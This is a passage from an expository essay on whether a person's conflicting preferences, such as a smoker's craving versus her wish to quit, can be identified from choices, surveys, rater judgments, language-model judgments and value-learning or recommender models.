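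Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck showed in 2020 what an economist can learn from a group without knowing which frame is free of error. Suppose 70 percent of a group of smokers accept a cigarette if they can smell tobacco and 20 percent if they can't, and chance determines who is in which frame. If the smell never makes anyone *less* likely to accept, then 20 percent would smoke in both frames, 30 percent would abstain in both, and the other 50 percent would switch. Goldin and Reck assume that people whose choices don't depend on the frame choose what they truly prefer. So among these consistent choosers, the share who prefer smoking is

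$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.3} = 40\%$$

To apply the 40 percent to everyone, the economist must also assume that people's preferences are unrelated to whether the frame sways them, at least among otherwise similar people. Without that assumption, the share of the whole group who prefer smoking could be anywhere from 20 percent, if everyone who switches really prefers to abstain, to 70 percent, if they all prefer to smoke.

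The assumption may be reasonable for a pension form, where the people swayed by a default could simply be busy. It is less plausible for smoking, because a large share of those trying to quit may switch. Ana switches, so the method infers her preference from people who differ from her in just this respect. The method would also misclassify Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes the drug in every frame and so counts as truly preferring it.

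### The rational agent inside

Economists sometimes call the attempt to correct people's inconsistent preferences "preference purification". In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that it presupposes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. As Beck explains their argument, this inner agent would have to produce coherent preferences, which the shell then distorts. No plausible psychological theory supports the existence of such an agent, so economists would have no pure preferences to recover.

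This objection is strongest against methods that assume Ana's true ranking is already in her head. It is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, who take no position on whether people have true utility functions. An economist can say that the visitors in Britain looked the wrong way when crossing the road without supposing that they had an inner self who looked the right way.

Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and his coauthors with the example of a woman who cares about her health but goes on sugar binges and regrets them. He thought it obvious that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, whatever mechanisms she has in her head. Beck turns this reply into a definition. A person's purified preferences are the ones they would have if their attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to their actual attitudes. If the woman intends to stay healthy, believes this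 requires choosing fruit, and believes the choice is up to her, coherence requires her to intend to choose fruit, even if nothing in her brain has already generated that intention.

The definition uses preferences that nobody actually has, so its defenders must explain why those preferences matter. Beck answers that preferences are evidence of what is good for people and don't make it good. If so, the preferences of a coherent version of a person can be informative even though the actual person lacks them, much as an expert's opinion can be.

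A harder problem is that the woman could also become coherent by giving up her intention to stay healthy, which takes only one change. Beck would break such ties with common knowledge about welfare, such as that health is generally good for people. He accepts that a coherent preference for cake would outweigh this general evidence. But in cases like Ana's, the dispute is often about whether she should change the craving or the wish to be rid of it. If the tie-breaker decides those cases, the result depends largely on beliefs about health.

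Coherence may not require Ana to change, because Jeffrey's theory counts her conflicting preferences as consistent. If she has no intention or belief that clashes with smoking, she is already her own closest coherent version, and Beck's procedure would leave her an unwilling addict.

### Rules that people endorse and break

Economists can also ask people which of their choices they regard as mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in an experiment with 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They used six standard axioms about choices between lotteries, including transitivity.

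The experiment had three stages. First, participants saw each axiom as a rule about coloured circles, which stood for unspecified lotteries, and decided whether to let it determine their choices. Someone who adopted transitivity and picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Someone who didn't adopt it would choose between A and C themselves. Next, participants made 33 choices among lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck selected to provoke violations. Finally, participants saw which of their choices conflicted with the rules they had adopted, and could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do neither. Any of these decisions could determine what they were paid.

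Participants might have adopted the axioms to please the experimenters or to save effort. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that gives C rather than A to anyone who prefers A to B and B to C. On average, about 85 percent of participants adopted each standard axiom and about 11 percent adopted each opposite.

Adopting an axiom didn't make people more likely to follow it. Those who had adopted one broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows what participants did about the conflicts, in percent. Its last two rows come from a later online experiment with 500 people on a single axiom, independence. This axiom requires that mixing the same third lottery into two others doesn't reverse someone's preference between them.

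| Rule in conflict with choices | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six axioms (468 conflicts) | 37 | 13 | 47 | 3 |
| Their opposites (124) | 33 | 35 | 20 | 11 |
| Independence, online (471) | 40 | 24 | 31 | 5 |
| Its opposite, online (216) | 41 | 22 | 31 | 6 |

In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard axiom usually changed the choices, so by their own judgment the choices were mistakes. When the conflict was with the opposite of an axiom, they usually dropped the rule. How often people changed their choices varied a lot between axioms. They did so in 78 percent of conflicts with the axiom that removing an unchosen option shouldn't affect the choice, but in only 29 percent of conflicts with the most popular axiom, which requires choosing a lottery that offers better chances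 of winning more. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that some people left conflicts alone because they were tired of revising.

The online results are more troubling, because people were just as likely to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence itself. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to noisier answers online, but the result also suggests that some people follow whichever rule is on the screen. The revisions also don't clearly reflect better thinking. Participants with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often.

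Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, show people their own inconsistent answers to hypothetical questions about investing for retirement and let them reconsider, without showing them a rule. This reduces the pressure to obey a rule, but as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, it makes it harder to know whether the new answers express a principle the person accepts. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments that try to separate mistakes from intentional violations, and describes the two main approaches as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching".

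Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment provides only modest evidence of second-order preferences. Wanting one's choices to be transitive is a preference about one's preferences, and many participants kept to it when their own choices conflicted with it. But the instructions told participants not to adopt a rule if they could think of situations where it wouldn't give them their favourite option. Someone could therefore adopt transitivity only because they expected it to get them what they already wanted.

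The axioms also concern only how preferences relate to one another. Ana's current ranking and the ranking she wishes she had are both transitive, so endorsing transitivity gives her no reason to favour either. An experiment closer to her case would offer her the rule "abstain, even when you can smell tobacco", and later show her the evenings when she broke it.

### When the act of choosing matters

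Even choices free of mistakes may be a poor guide to policy if people care about the act of choosing as well as what they get. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, call this the non-comparability problem and illustrate it with an example from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. But she would rather someone else decided and gave her all of it, so an official who copied her choice would not give her the outcome she prefers.

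Asking Norma whether she wants to hand over the decision doesn't help, because she can't choose to get all the money without having chosen it. If she knew that the other person would give her everything, she would feel responsible for letting that happen and would split the money herself.

More data of this kind wouldn't help either. Let $U(X,x)$ be the utility of choosing $x$ from menu $X$, and add any amount $W(X)$ that depends only on the menu:

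$$\tilde U(X,x) = U(X,x) + W(X)$$

Like the standard of comparison in Ji's model, the added amount doesn't affect what she picks from a given menu, so her choices within menus can't show whether she is better off with one menu than with another.

For example, say Ana has reached the point where she abstains even when cigarettes are available. The government is considering a ban.

| | Smokes, no ban | Abstains, no ban | Abstains under a ban |
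|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is proud of resisting | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana finds resisting tiring | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Ana abstains in both rows, with or without the ban. But the ban leaves her 2 points worse off in the first row, because it takes away something she was proud of, and 1 point better off in the second. Her willingness to lock up her own cigarettes isn't clear evidence either, because locking them up might make her ashamed or proud, and a government ban would cause neither feeling. Ji adds that even complete information wouldn't settle what to do, because a parent who knows that a child will feel guilty about an unfinished chore may think the guilt is good for the child.

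Bernheim and colleagues propose combining choices with reports of feelings. People report how much guilt, satisfaction and other feelings they would expect from each option. The economist uses their choices to estimate the weight of each feeling, then applies those weights to situations where somebody else decides. In an online experiment on dividing money, participants were better off by this measure when a computer selected a division, without revealing the alternative, than when they selected the same division themselves. The difference was larger for less equal divisions. Their choices therefore exaggerated how much they gained from a more equal division, and could even suggest that they wanted a computer to give them the equal division when they would have preferred the unequal one.

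The problem also seems to arise outside the laboratory. In surveys, people reported that unpleasant feelings made them put off decisions about money, health and careers, and that they had similar feelings about setting aside time to make them. They also expected to benefit more from measures meant to improve their behaviour, such as higher penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early, if those measures were voluntary.

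This approach works better for Norma than for Ana. Norma's guilt influences her choices, so an economist can estimate how much she minds it. But the weights still come from choices, so they measure how much shame about smoking influences Ana, not how much it should. The economist would again have to decide which of Ana's choices to use.

### Choices people would want to repeat

In *Which choices merit deference?*, João Ferreira (2022) compares three ways of selecting the choices that indicate someone's welfare. An economist could use choices that don't depend on the context, or choices based on reasons. Ferreira proposes letting people decide, by using "confirmed" choices, the ones that people say at the time of the welfare evaluation they would want themselves to repeat. He argues that these are a more reliable guide than the other two.

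The proposal can rank Ana's options where unambiguous choice could not. If she says on a calm morning that she would want to abstain again but not to smoke again, only the evenings when she abstained count, and abstaining ranks above smoking. The economist needs no evidence that the smell of tobacco misled her. The same question can also distinguish Frankfurt's three addicts, who all take the drug. The willing addict would say he wants to take it again, the unwilling addict wouldn't, and the wanton might have no view.

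But wanting to repeat a choice is different from endorsing the desire behind it. The man who wanted to be rid of his taste for Porsches might still be glad he bought one, and want to do it again. Someone may also not want to repeat a choice for reasons unrelated to that desire. If Ana says she wouldn't want to have last night's cigarette again, her reason may only be that it was raining on the balcony.

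Bernheim and Rangel's argument against choices about choices applies here too. On a calm morning, Ana is as far from the temptation to smoke as when she decides to abstain, and she might confirm her choice to smoke if someone asked her on the balcony. Ferreira's rule fixes the time of the question, but whoever schedules the evaluation can then influence the answer. A defender could say that people's considered views about their own choices deserve some authority even if they change with the time of day. That may well be right, but it is a claim about whose judgment should count, which Ana's choices can't establish.

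Some people would also confirm both sides of a conflict. Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study did not resolve more than a third of the conflicts between their choices and the standard axioms, even when they could see both the rule and the choices. Ana might want to repeat both smoking a cigarette with an old friend and spending an evening at home without smoking. Both choices would then count, and neither smoking nor abstaining would rank above the other.

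## How people judge which desires belong to the true self

Ana's view of her own choices may change from morning to evening, so a designer who wanted a steadier judgment could ask other people which of her desires is really hers. Most people will readily say who someone is "deep down", or what psychologists call the person's "true self". If they used Frankfurt's test, they would pick the desires Ana endorses. In experiments, people's answers also depend on which desires they themselves approve of.

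### Changes for better and worse

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) reported three studies of these judgments. In the first, 130 participants read about people unlike themselves who had changed. Some changes were morally good, some bad, and some neutral, such as switching between a Mac and a PC. Participants chose whether each change came from the person's true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect of his being"), from a surface self learned from society, or from neither. They chose the true self more often for good changes than for bad ones. The effect was very large. The moral type of change explained about 39 percent of the variation in answers not explained by other factors.

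Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study with 803 Americans and found a smaller but still substantial effect of 20 percent. Here are the percentages who chose the true self in four of their eight moral stories:

| Story | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 79 | 50 |
| Alcoholism | 65 | 35 |
| Romantic partner | 63 | 68 |
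| Boss | 44 | 59 |

The boss story is an exception, perhaps because people suspect that a boss who turns kind is pretending. On a separate nine-point scale, good changes scored higher than bad ones in all eight stories. But participants still traced about half of the bad changes to the true self, so approval influences these judgments but doesn't fully determine them.

The second study, with 201 participants, used changes that liberals and conservatives value differently, such as an atheist becoming religious or someone who denied global warming coming to support the environment. Participants rated how far they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling them to the new way of life. Each political side agreed more when it shared the new values. This effect was small in the original study (4 percent) but much larger in Lee and Feldman's replication (35 percent). American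 politics may have become more divisive in between, though Lee and Feldman also changed the response scale. Their average ratings, out of 9, were:

| | Change towards liberal values | Change towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal participants | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Conservative participants | 5.6 | 6.6 |

### When reflection and desire conflict

The third study tests whether people favour reflection over desire, which the first two don't, because someone can change without being at odds with themselves. In one version of that study, a man felt a strong distaste for anyone who engaged in homosexual behaviour, but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. In the other, a man strongly desired to sleep with other men, but concluded on reflection that this was wrong. Participants judged whether the man's belief was part of his true self.

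Liberals tended to include the accepting belief in the true self but not the condemning one, and conservatives did the opposite. So neither group simply identified the true self with reflection, which would mean including the belief in both versions, or with raw feeling, which would mean including it in neither.

Lee and Feldman left this study out, partly because it involves religion. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists only their replication of the 2014 paper. There is therefore less evidence about inner conflict than about change, but it comes from more than one study.

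Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, gave 54 undergraduates one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels and acts on a pull towards discrimination. In the other, which resembles Huckleberry Finn's situation, he believes in favouring his own race but feels a pull towards equality. Both stories state that Jim wishes he could stop feeling the pull, so he has the same kind of second-order desire in each. Participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree):

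| Statement | Pull towards equality | Pull towards discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Jim values this | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| His true self draws him to it | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| His feelings draw him to it | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| His beliefs draw him to it | 6.3 | 6.6 |

Participants' ratings of Jim's feelings and beliefs did not differ reliably between the two stories, but they drew different conclusions about what he values. They tended to count the urge he disowns as his own only when it was good. The tendency was mild, since 4.1 is less than a point below the neutral answer of 5.

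Another of their experiments measured second-order desires separately. 327 people read about someone who did something good or bad, such as giving a homeless man a jacket or smashing a car window, either deliberately or on an overwhelming impulse. They rated how much the action reflected the person's true self and how much the person wanted to have the impulse. Acting on an overwhelming impulse lowered the rating of how much the person wanted it by more than a point out of 9, for both good and bad actions. It lowered the true-self rating from 7.1 to 6.1 for bad actions, but only from 7.2 to 7.1 for good ones. People can apparently doubt that someone wanted a generous impulse and still think it reflects that person's true self.

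These results weaken some of the examples that philosophers use to test theories of levels. The wish to abstain seems to belong to the true self of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but most readers also think he should abstain. Huck's sympathy for Jim, the escaping slave, seems to belong to Huck's true self, and most readers approve of that sympathy too. A reader's intuition about either case may come from approving of the desire rather than from the desire's level.

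### Happiness, other cultures and oneself

Approval also affects judgments that sound purely psychological. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe asked participants to rate the happiness of people described as cheerful and satisfied with their lives. The average rating was 6.3 out of 7 for people who lived morally good lives and 5.2 for those who didn't. Participants also read about an assassin or a robber who acted against his own decision. They thought he showed weakness of will if he had decided to quit and then committed another crime (5.7 out of 9), but not if he had decided to carry on and then couldn't bring himself to do it (2.7).

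True-self ratings statistically accounted for part of each difference, but that doesn't prove they caused it. To test this, the researchers told another 570 people in advance that the character was good or evil at his core. This moved judgments in the expected direction overall, but it moved judgments of what he *valued*, which matter most here, by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The causal evidence for those judgments is therefore weak.

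In a passage reproduced in AKBAN's *Weekend quote* (2017), Julian De Freitas and colleagues report that participants in all four cultures they tested believed in a morally good true self, and that misanthropes did too. This belief may take time to develop. Heiphetz (2018) found that adults, but not children, thought a person would change more if their good moral beliefs turned bad than if their bad ones turned good.

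People judge their own true selves even more favourably. Lee and Feldman asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they believed a true self was morally good and how far they believed it was bad. On average, participants rated their own true selves 83 for good and 15 for bad, and the average person's 72 and 27. Christy (2016) found that thinking about their own immoral behaviour made people feel they knew themselves less well. Ana may therefore be no more neutral than an outsider. If she is ashamed of smoking, she may say the craving isn't really her for the same reason a disapproving stranger would.

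### Why people think the true self is good

One explanation is self-flattery, since everyone benefits from believing they are good deep down. But in a reply in Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, the psychologist Nina Strohminger points out that people make the same judgment about others. That rules out simple vanity but not every kind of motivated reasoning. For example, a liberal might like to think that a man who condemns homosexuality secretly agrees with liberals. Another possible explanation, general optimism about human nature, is harder to reconcile with the results for misanthropes.

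Newman, De Freitas and Knobe suggest two other explanations. People may have a bias in favour of human beings, or they may tend to think that anything with an essence has a good one. They note that values also shape judgments about what counts as a "true work of art" or a "true scientist". Judgments about nations could help decide between them. If people think a country's good qualities show what it is really about and its bad ones don't, a bias in favour of human beings can't be the whole explanation.

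The concept could also be evaluative, so that calling a desire part of someone's true self partly means that it is worth acting on. A person who lets their values influence the answer would then be using the phrase correctly. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method of showing people their own inconsistencies could test this. Researchers could show participants that they had treated Jim's two urges differently and ask whether they wanted to change their ratings. Participants who regarded the difference as a bias should want to change them, while those who meant to make a value judgment should want to keep them.

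Social convention is another possible explanation. Lee and Feldman found that participants gave higher true-self ratings to changes they thought fitted social norms. But most of the correlations were between about 0.1 and 0.3, so convention probably explains only a small part of the pattern.

### Mistake or value judgment

In 2017 Strohminger, Knobe and Newman reviewed this research and doubted that the true self, as people ordinarily think of it, exists. If a liberal and a conservative can know all the same facts about a man's mind and still disagree about who he really is, it is hard to see what further fact they disagree about.

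Bias in people's judgments about the true self doesn't prove that there is no true self. Sports fans may overrate their own team's players, but some players are still better than others. Cognition and Culture's *Is there really no such thing as the true self?* raises the possibility that "true self" refers to something psychologists could check. One candidate would be Arpaly and Schroeder's idea of a person's most thoroughly integrated states. In that case, the true self would be real, but ordinary judgments would be unreliable evidence about it.

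Knobe had earlier suggested a more accommodating reading, on which true-self talk is legitimate but is a way of arguing about how someone should live. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes his discussion of Mark Pierpont, a man committed to overcoming his homosexuality. Knobe thought people would disagree about Pierpont's true self because they disagree about "what sorts of lives are really worth living". The writer Noah Millman replied that the real Pierpont is the one in conflict, since both the desires and the repression come from him. Participants in most of these experiments would find it hard to give that answer, because they are asked about one side of the conflict at a time or must choose a single source for a change.

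### Raters who report their own approval

Either reading is a problem for a developer who asks raters which of someone's desires is authentic and treats the answers as facts about that person. Suppose 80 of 100 raters disapprove of smoking, and each rater picks the desire they approve of. Ana's desire to abstain gets 80 votes. A contented smoker's faint desire to abstain also gets 80 votes, even though he endorses his craving. A value model trained on these labels would learn the raters' opinion of smoking and nothing about either person's second-order desires.

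Real raters are less extreme, but the mix of raters still affects the results. Lee and Feldman's sample had almost twice as many liberals as conservatives, and participants rated changes towards liberal values an average of 0.37 points higher than changes towards conservative ones. If we count only liberals and conservatives and weight the two groups equally, the gap shrinks to 0.08. A balanced pool prevents one side from dominating the average, but it can't remove a preference that nearly all raters share, such as disapproval of smoking.

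A narrower question would help more, such as whether Ana has said that she wants to be rid of her craving. Participants rated Jim's feelings and beliefs much the same in both stories, so raters can describe a conflict fairly even if they don't judge it neutrally. But they may fill gaps in the record with charitable guesses. In the experiment on impulses, participants thought people had wanted their good impulses somewhat more than their bad ones (5.5 against 4.8). A developer could also measure the bias by giving raters pairs of stories like Jim's, with the same conflict but opposite content, and ask for their moral opinion separately, much as CoVal separates personal rankings from rankings for the world.

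### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge people's desires. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, describe systems that ask a model how much a person would pay for an item and then estimate a utility function from the answers. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. Studies of moral bias in these models have looked at judgments about motives and intentions, which are similar to true-self judgments but not the same.

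In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared five models with two human samples on a story about a doctor who discovers a colleague's fraudulent billing. The models ranked the doctor's character across his possible responses in broadly the same way as people did. But on a six-point scale, they rated his wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, and his wish to harm the colleague 1.07 points lower. Every model rated him as caring more about others if he reported the fraud than if he kept quiet, but people did not. The models seem to infer good motives from good behaviour more readily than people do.

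Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found a similar pattern in four Claude models and in Gemma 4 12B, a smaller model whose internal activity they could examine. They trained simple detectors, called probes, to estimate how strongly Gemma represented each motive before it answered. When the doctor reported the fraud, Gemma rated his sense of duty and concern for others higher than the probes indicated. Its ratings of his hostility were low, but so were the probes' estimates, so the ratings didn't conceal a harsher internal judgment.

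In a similar story about an insurance employee, people suggested a hostile motive in roughly 8 to 16 percent of their answers, while Gemma did so in at most 1 percent. When the researchers added a grudge to the story, Gemma suggested a hostile motive in 55 to 93 percent of its answers. A model judging Ana's desires might likewise overlook an unflattering one unless the record includes a reason for her to have it.

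Training may introduce some of this bias. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful, a pattern called the Knobe effect. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli tested three families of language models on 80 stories about such side effects in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). The effect was much stronger after fine-tuning, the later training that makes a model follow instructions. They removed the effect by replacing the activity in one critical layer with activity from the model before fine-tuning.

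The Knobe effect is a tendency to see bad outcomes as more intentional, whereas people in the true-self studies are less willing to attribute bad desires to the person. A model could therefore show one bias without the other. Giving it both versions of Jim's story would test this directly.

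## How a learner could tell which level speaks for the person

Outside judges tend to credit Ana with the desires they approve of, so a designer might instead rely on a value learner, a system that infers what someone values from what they choose, say or approve. But even a complete record of Ana's choices wouldn't show which of her two rankings she is trying, and perhaps failing, to follow.

### Opposite wants behind the same behaviour

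Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function $R$, which scores what they want, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all their biases and lapses. The learner sees only the behaviour, $\pi$, and looks for a pair that would produce it:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose Ana smokes every evening. A planner that picks the highest-scoring option would produce this behaviour from her current ranking. A planner that picks the *lowest*-scoring option would produce it from the ranking she wishes she had, which puts abstaining first. A planner that picks the highest-scoring option except when there is a smell of tobacco could also produce it from that wished-for ranking.

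Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their argument is that for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward. They assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer wouldn't help. Interviewing Ana wouldn't help either, because her answers are also behaviour and might come from a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants.

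Scientists can often tolerate this kind of ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, points out that if two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use to predict. But an assistant also has to act, and if it gives Ana what she wants, it will buy cigarettes under one of these reward functions and throw them away under another.

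When too many explanations fit, the usual remedy is Occam's razor, which means choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum. One combines a reward function that gives a point for whatever the person does with a planner that collects as many points as possible, which implies that the person never makes a mistake.

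We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible pair from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner aim for the lowest score, the behaviour stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair has a one-character name.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is much more complicated than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full description of the planner would have to include the size of this effect for each product and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

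Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The formula for fitting reward models contains one such assumption, that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this too strong, because people also make systematic mistakes. They suggest that people can judge each other's wants and mistakes only because people already share normative assumptions.

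Few engineers would worry about a planner that always picks the worst option, and they can exclude it. The planner that gives in to the smell of tobacco is harder to exclude, because Bernheim and Rangel's model of addiction describes a person much like that. Informed people therefore disagree about the assumption that would settle Ana's case.

It may help to look at how a person reaches a choice. In an example from the paper, Alice has a very strong hand at poker, and her opponent, Bob, is playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. Her call is the same either way, but the calculation behind it differs. If she worked out her chances from the cards, she expected to win, so she wants the money. If she judged by Bob's confidence, she expected to lose, so she wants Bob. To use this method on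 a real person, we would have to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

### An impulsive and a reflective system

Some models of online platforms make an explicit normative assumption about which level speaks for the person. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) divides a user into an impulsive system and a reflective one, and treats the reflective system's preferences as the user's actual preferences. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want a refill, or may hope the host will move the bowl away.

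In their model, a user looks at one item after another, such as a series of short videos. Four numbers describe the situation:

- The value, $v$, is how much the reflective system gets on average from each item while it is still interested.
- The outside option, $W$, is what the user gives up by spending time on an item.
- The span, $q$, is the probability after each item that the reflective system is still interested.
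- The moreishness, $p$, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive system, so that the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

The reflective system stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average. After that, the user gets nothing from the videos but can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive system, which takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. The expected length of a session, $T$, and its net value to the user, $S$, are therefore

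$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Suppose Ana gains 2 points from each video she enjoys and loses 1 point of time on every video she watches. If nothing is moreish and the span is 8/9, she watches nine videos on average and enjoys them all, for a net gain of 9 points. If the span and the moreishness are both 0.8, she still watches nine on average, but she enjoys five and is stuck for the other four, so her net gain is only 1 point. A platform that records only the length of her sessions can't distinguish these cases.

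The platform may then make things worse while trying to please her. Here is what happens if the span stays at 0.8 and the platform makes its videos more and more moreish:

| Moreishness | Videos per session | Net value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As the app's content gets more moreish, Ana's sessions get longer until they are worth nothing to her. Beyond that point she stops visiting, because her reflective system decides whether to open the app and can foresee how the evening will go. The model therefore explains why someone might delete an app they have been using more than ever. But moreish content isn't always bad for users. Funnier videos, for instance, may be both harder to leave and more worth watching.

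Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to tell which kind of session it is providing. It could ask users how satisfied they were and compare their answers with session length. If moreishness is higher than span, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer. The platform could also ask users how long they had meant to stay. In the second nine-video case, Ana would say five videos, and the platform could use the extra four to estimate how moreish the content is.

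A platform could also insert a pause, which gives people who were only hooked a chance to leave, while those still interested will carry on. Automatic playback has the opposite effect. If turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These tests work only if the designer is right about how pauses and automatic playback affect people, which the data alone can't establish.

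Even a perfect test of this kind wouldn't fully settle which level speaks for the person. The reflective system in the model has first-order preferences, about videos and time. A user who leaves during a pause may disown their taste for gossip or may just need to sleep. The assumption that reflection represents the person can also be challenged, since Huckleberry Finn concluded on reflection that he should turn Jim in.

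### Whether people come back

Surveys and pauses give a platform much less data than ordinary use does. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose inferring value from when people return. They assume that an impulsive session makes someone likely to come back soon, but that this effect fades quickly, while a worthwhile session has a weaker and more lasting effect. The rate at which a user visits at time $t$ is

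$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left(\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1(t-t')} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway, and the sum runs over the times $t'$ of all earlier visits. $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ measure how many further visits a session prompts through impulse and through value, and both depend on what the user saw. The effect of impulse fades at rate $\beta_1$, and the effect of value fades at the slower rate $\beta_2$.

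In most of their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues set the two rates to 4 and 1. Suppose time is measured in days and a session prompts as many visits through the impulsive effect as through the other. Just after the session, the impulsive effect is four times as strong as the other, but a day later it is only a fifth as strong. If Ana returns within an hour of watching gossip but rarely the next day, the model attributes her visits mostly to impulse.

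They prove that enough data will separate the two effects if they fade at different rates and some further conditions hold. One of these conditions is that the times of earlier visits don't influence what the platform shows. A platform that used the method as intended, to update its recommendations from those visits, would break this condition. In simulations with 1,000 items, recommending by the estimated lasting value gave users the most value possible. Recommending by a mixture of value and impulse gave them little more than half as much once the two conflicted even slightly. When both effects faded at the same rate, the method could not separate them.

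The simulated users behaved exactly according to the model's assumptions, so these results show that the method works if those assumptions are true, but they don't test whether people behave that way. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to keep using services they find valuable. But their model excludes long-term addiction, which is Ana's original problem. She has returned to cigarettes for years, so a learner that took lasting return as the sign of value would rank smoking among the most worthwhile things in her life.

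### The cost of steering a system

Users can also change their behaviour to influence what a platform learns. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, a user's reflective system decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and the impulsive system determines for how long. The algorithm tries to maximise the time users spend.

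One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer holds their attention for longer, so the algorithm prefers to play the singer. Suppose that calm music is worth 1 point per recommendation to this person and the singer 0.8. Refusing the singer costs 0.8 points now and gains 0.2 points each time the algorithm plays calm music afterwards, so the person needs more than four such recommendations to come out ahead. In general, if the better item has a reward of $r_b$ and the tempting one $r_a$, the user must look ahead more than

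$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

steps, including the present one. This gives five steps here. The threshold applies when so many other users like the singer that the algorithm plays the singer by default. Someone who looks less far ahead accepts every song, and the algorithm goes on recommending the singer.

Under this formula, the closer the tempting item comes in value to the better one, the more foresight the user needs to refuse it. If the singer were worth 0.9 points, the user would have to look ahead ten steps. Many people who would prefer calm music may therefore never show a learner that preference in their behaviour.

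A button that signals disinterest can help, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. Suppose each press loses the user 0.1 points and the singer holds their attention twice as long as calm music does. Shirali finds that the necessary foresight then falls from 5 steps to 3.5. Pressing the button reveals to the algorithm what kind of user they are, so they no longer have to refuse the singer every time and can listen to nearly half of the singer's songs.

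This mathematical result assumes that users know exactly what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. Real users may not know that the button does anything. But the model gives a reason to treat a press as stronger evidence than a click, since pressing takes some effort and brings no immediate reward.

### What one press of a button shows

Suppose Ana watches celebrity gossip most evenings, and a learner starts with even odds on whether she endorses or disowns her interest in it. Her clicks fit both possibilities equally well, so the odds stay even.

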